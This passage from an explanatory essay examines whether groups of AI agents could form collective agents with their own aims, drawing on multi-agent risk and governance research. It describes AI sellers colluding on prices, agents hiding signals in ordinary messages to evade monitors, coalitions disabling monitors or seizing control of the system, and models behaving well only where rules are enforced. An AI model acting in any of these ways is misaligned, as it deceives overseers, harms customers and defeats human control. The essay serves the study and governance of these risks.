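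The researchers also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much to pollute. The researchers changed how much the citizens valued pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict each country's new pollution level by treating the country as one agent. For comparison, they measured the error from assuming that the changes had no effect.

| How each country decides | Error if it is treated as one agent | Error if nothing is assumed to change |
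| --- | --- | --- |
| It maximises the citizens' total benefit, with payments that reward honest reports | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| It takes the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, chosen at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The first rule was bound to do well, because adding up the citizens' formulas gives a formula of the same shape for the country. The median vote is more informative, because nothing guaranteed that it would work. The random rule failed partly because nobody could predict the pollution level accurately without knowing which citizen would decide. The test therefore doesn't clearly distinguish a divided group from an erratic one. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss applying their definition to groups of language models but report no experiment on one.

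### Has anyone found such a group of AI systems?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between new abilities and new goals. A termite colony can build a mound that one termite could not, which is a new ability. Saying that the colony's goal is to build a mound also helps to predict its behaviour, although this may describe any single termite poorly.

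Their main AI examples are hypothetical. Separate programs that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and make new chemicals might together design dangerous compounds. As an example of a new goal, they imagine a group of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only increases engagement or filters out content that users dislike, but together the bots systematically shift users' political views.

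Whether the bots have a political goal as a group depends on how they would respond to change. If users' tastes changed so that the most engaging posts pushed opinion the other way, bots that were only increasing engagement would follow the new tastes, while a group with a political goal would look for another way to keep pushing in the original direction. Someone who saw only the original shift in opinion couldn't tell the two apart.

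Hammond and colleagues call discussions of whether AI systems could form a collective agent "necessarily quite speculative". As of February 2025, they knew of no collective agency among advanced AI agents, though simple robots inspired by termites had built large structures without central control. Later experiments have found shared conventions, high prices and copied mistakes, but none has shown a group that kept pursuing its own aim by new means after someone blocked the old ones.

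*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is mainly about ability. They suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task humans can routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it. For example, an agent asked for a financial report might ask a second agent to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to write code that analyses trends. The first agent would then combine the results.

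Tomašev and colleagues argue that economics favours combining specialised agents. The best general model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will buy cheaper specialists, and standard ways for agents to communicate will make the specialists easy to combine. General ability could build up gradually, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better way of assigning tasks. They say that their framework is about future networks, not present ones.

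Part of their case has weakened since they wrote it. They noted that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. A year later, the best models often finished tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so a single system may reach general ability first. Their argument about cost still applies, because a company has little reason to use an expensive model where a cheap one works.

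Even a patchwork that could do every human task might have no aims of its own. In the financial team, the aim comes from whoever asked for the report. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups that solve problems no member can solve, and for tightly connected clusters that last. Those signs would help detect a powerful group, but they wouldn't show whether it was still working for its users.

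### Sellers that act as one

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) write in *Institutional AI* that "a collective of safe agents is not a safe collective by default". They argue that agents that behave well alone can drift into collusion through repeated dealings with each other, even if each one pursues only the goal its owner gave it.

A market with two sellers shows how. Each seller chooses how much to produce, production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus the total amount produced. If the sellers compete, each produces 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If both produce only 3, the price rises to 6 and each earns 18. One seller could earn 20.25 by producing 4.5 while the other produced 3, but if the market repeats, it might then lose the other's cooperation.

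Two sellers that collude in this way produce as much in total as a single seller with no competitors. If demand grew so that the price was 18 minus total output, a single seller would produce 9 units, and successful colluders would produce 4.5 each. Treating the pair as one agent that maximises joint profit would predict both results. Collusion may therefore be the most realistic route to collective agency for today's AI agents. To test this, researchers would have to change the market after AI sellers began to collude and see whether the sellers responded as one agent.

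The example also shows how much depends on what "safe" means. A seller that maximises its owner's profit may be safe for the owner and bad for customers. If safety means only obeying an owner, it is easy to see how safe agents could form an unsafe group. If it also means foreseeing and avoiding harm to everyone affected, the agents would have a reason not to collude. They could still do harm together through ignorance or failed coordination, but that harm would need a different explanation.

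### What would play the part of selection?

Ant colonies owe their apparent aims to selection, and a result from Jørgensen and colleagues suggests how important that is. Roughly, a group isn't an agent in any useful sense if its members' rules never change in response to anything else, provided that the summary keeps all the information the members act on. A colony whose ants follow fixed rules therefore doesn't seem to be an agent over a single afternoon. The ants in a mill, for example, keep following the scent although it no longer leads anywhere. The colony has a much better claim to be an agent over many generations, because selection can change the rules when conditions change.

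For AI groups, some other process would have to adjust the members based on the group's results. Hammond and colleagues cite both training and the choices of deployers and users as sources of selection pressure.

Training agents together is the closest match. Suppose an agent can give up one point so that each of its four teammates gains one. Training on the agent's own score discourages this, but training on the team's score encourages it, because the team gains three points overall. The team may then learn to pursue the aim its developers chose, or a different aim that happened to earn the same score, just as a single system might learn to find red things instead of doors if all the doors in its training were red.

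Markets could also select whole teams of AI agents. This requires that teams differ, that their differences survive copying, and that some teams spread more than others. A company that saves a successful team's instructions, roles and memories and sells copies of them together meets all three conditions. Moltbook is far from meeting them, because its agents come and go separately and nobody copies whole communities. Buyers might select for teams that are honest and easy to stop or, as with single AI products, for teams that are hard to give up.

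Capable agents may not need selection to form a group with aims of its own. People can found a company with a shared plan on the day they meet, and AI agents that reason and communicate could in principle do the same. Hammond and colleagues suggest that agents might also come to rely on one another so heavily that preserving the group becomes useful for their separate tasks. This extends the argument for instrumental convergence from one planner to several, but there is much less evidence for it than there is that agents can collude.

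### Rules for the setting

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: rules for the market where agents deal with each other, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Agents would work in a controlled environment with limited access to the real world. Each would have an identity tied to a legal owner, and automatic pauses would interrupt dangerous chains of events. The researchers think a group might be easier to govern than a single powerful system, because visible interactions are easier to regulate than hidden reasoning. This advantage would shrink if the agents learned to hide signals in ordinary messages, and Pierucci and colleagues report that language models can do this.

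Agents in the controlled environment are useful only if their work reaches the outside world, and every channel for that work is also a possible route for harm. People could approve important actions, but if 10,000 agents each made one request an hour and each request took two minutes to check, more than 330 people would have to be checking at any given time. Safety checks also cost money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones unless buyers will pay extra for a safety certificate.

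It is also hard to assign responsibility for harm that no single agent caused. Tomašev and colleagues point to company law, which can hold a firm liable as one legal entity. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, draws a similar parallel and asks whether groups and AI systems could bear responsibility themselves. However, a fine has little effect on a group with no property. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents pay a deposit before taking on high-stakes work and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds that they acted maliciously or negligently.

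Pierucci and colleagues propose that a separate program enforce public rules. An agent that broke a rule might move from "active" to "warning", then to "fined" and "suspended", and could regain its status through good behaviour. The expected penalty has to exceed the gain from breaking the rule. In the market above, each colluding seller gains 2 per round, so if the program catches collusion only one time in five, the fine has to be more than 10.

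Their mathematical argument shows that a large enough penalty makes it unprofitable for one agent to break the rules while the others obey. It doesn't cover agents that break the rules together, a gap that matters especially for collective agency. A penalty of 5 would deter an agent that gains 4 by acting alone, but not three agents that gain 8 each by acting together. The people who set penalties would need to estimate what coalitions could gain, including from disabling the monitor.

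Enforcement has some experimental support. In a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared simulated markets that had no rules, a written ban on collusion in the agents' instructions, or monitoring and penalties. Monitoring and penalties reduced collusion compared with both alternatives. This is good evidence for enforcing rules in markets like these, but price collusion is easier to define in advance than an aim nobody has anticipated.

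The two proposals also differ on secrecy. Pierucci and colleagues want agents to know the rules and penalties, so that obeying is clearly the best choice. Tomašev and colleagues want to hide the exact triggers for intervention, because agents could otherwise stay just below them. A regulator could partly combine these approaches by publishing what it forbids and keeping its inspection methods secret, as tax authorities do. Under either approach, Tomašev and colleagues' warning applies that powerful people or the AI group itself could take control of the system. They add that many of their proposed measures don't yet exist in usable form.

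Pierucci and colleagues also suggest training new models on the behaviour of groups that operate under good rules. This might teach the models to cooperate well. But the training would, by design, make them sensitive to the rules around them, so they might learn to behave well only where someone enforces the rules.

### Testing the whole group

Hammond and colleagues recommend testing groups for dangerous abilities and goals before relying on them. Such tests are expensive because they run many copies of a model at once, and test environments realistic enough for the results to carry over are hard to build. Developers also can't easily inspect other companies' agents. Testing every combination is impractical, since even 20 different agents can form 15,504 groups of five.

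Testers could start with the AI teams that companies sell, and with groups that share money, memory or control of important systems. To look for a collective aim, they could block the group's usual way of getting a result, replace some of its members, or change its instructions. Resistance to these changes alone wouldn't prove much, as the pandemic example showed. It would be more worrying if the group found a new route to the same result after its users told it to stop.
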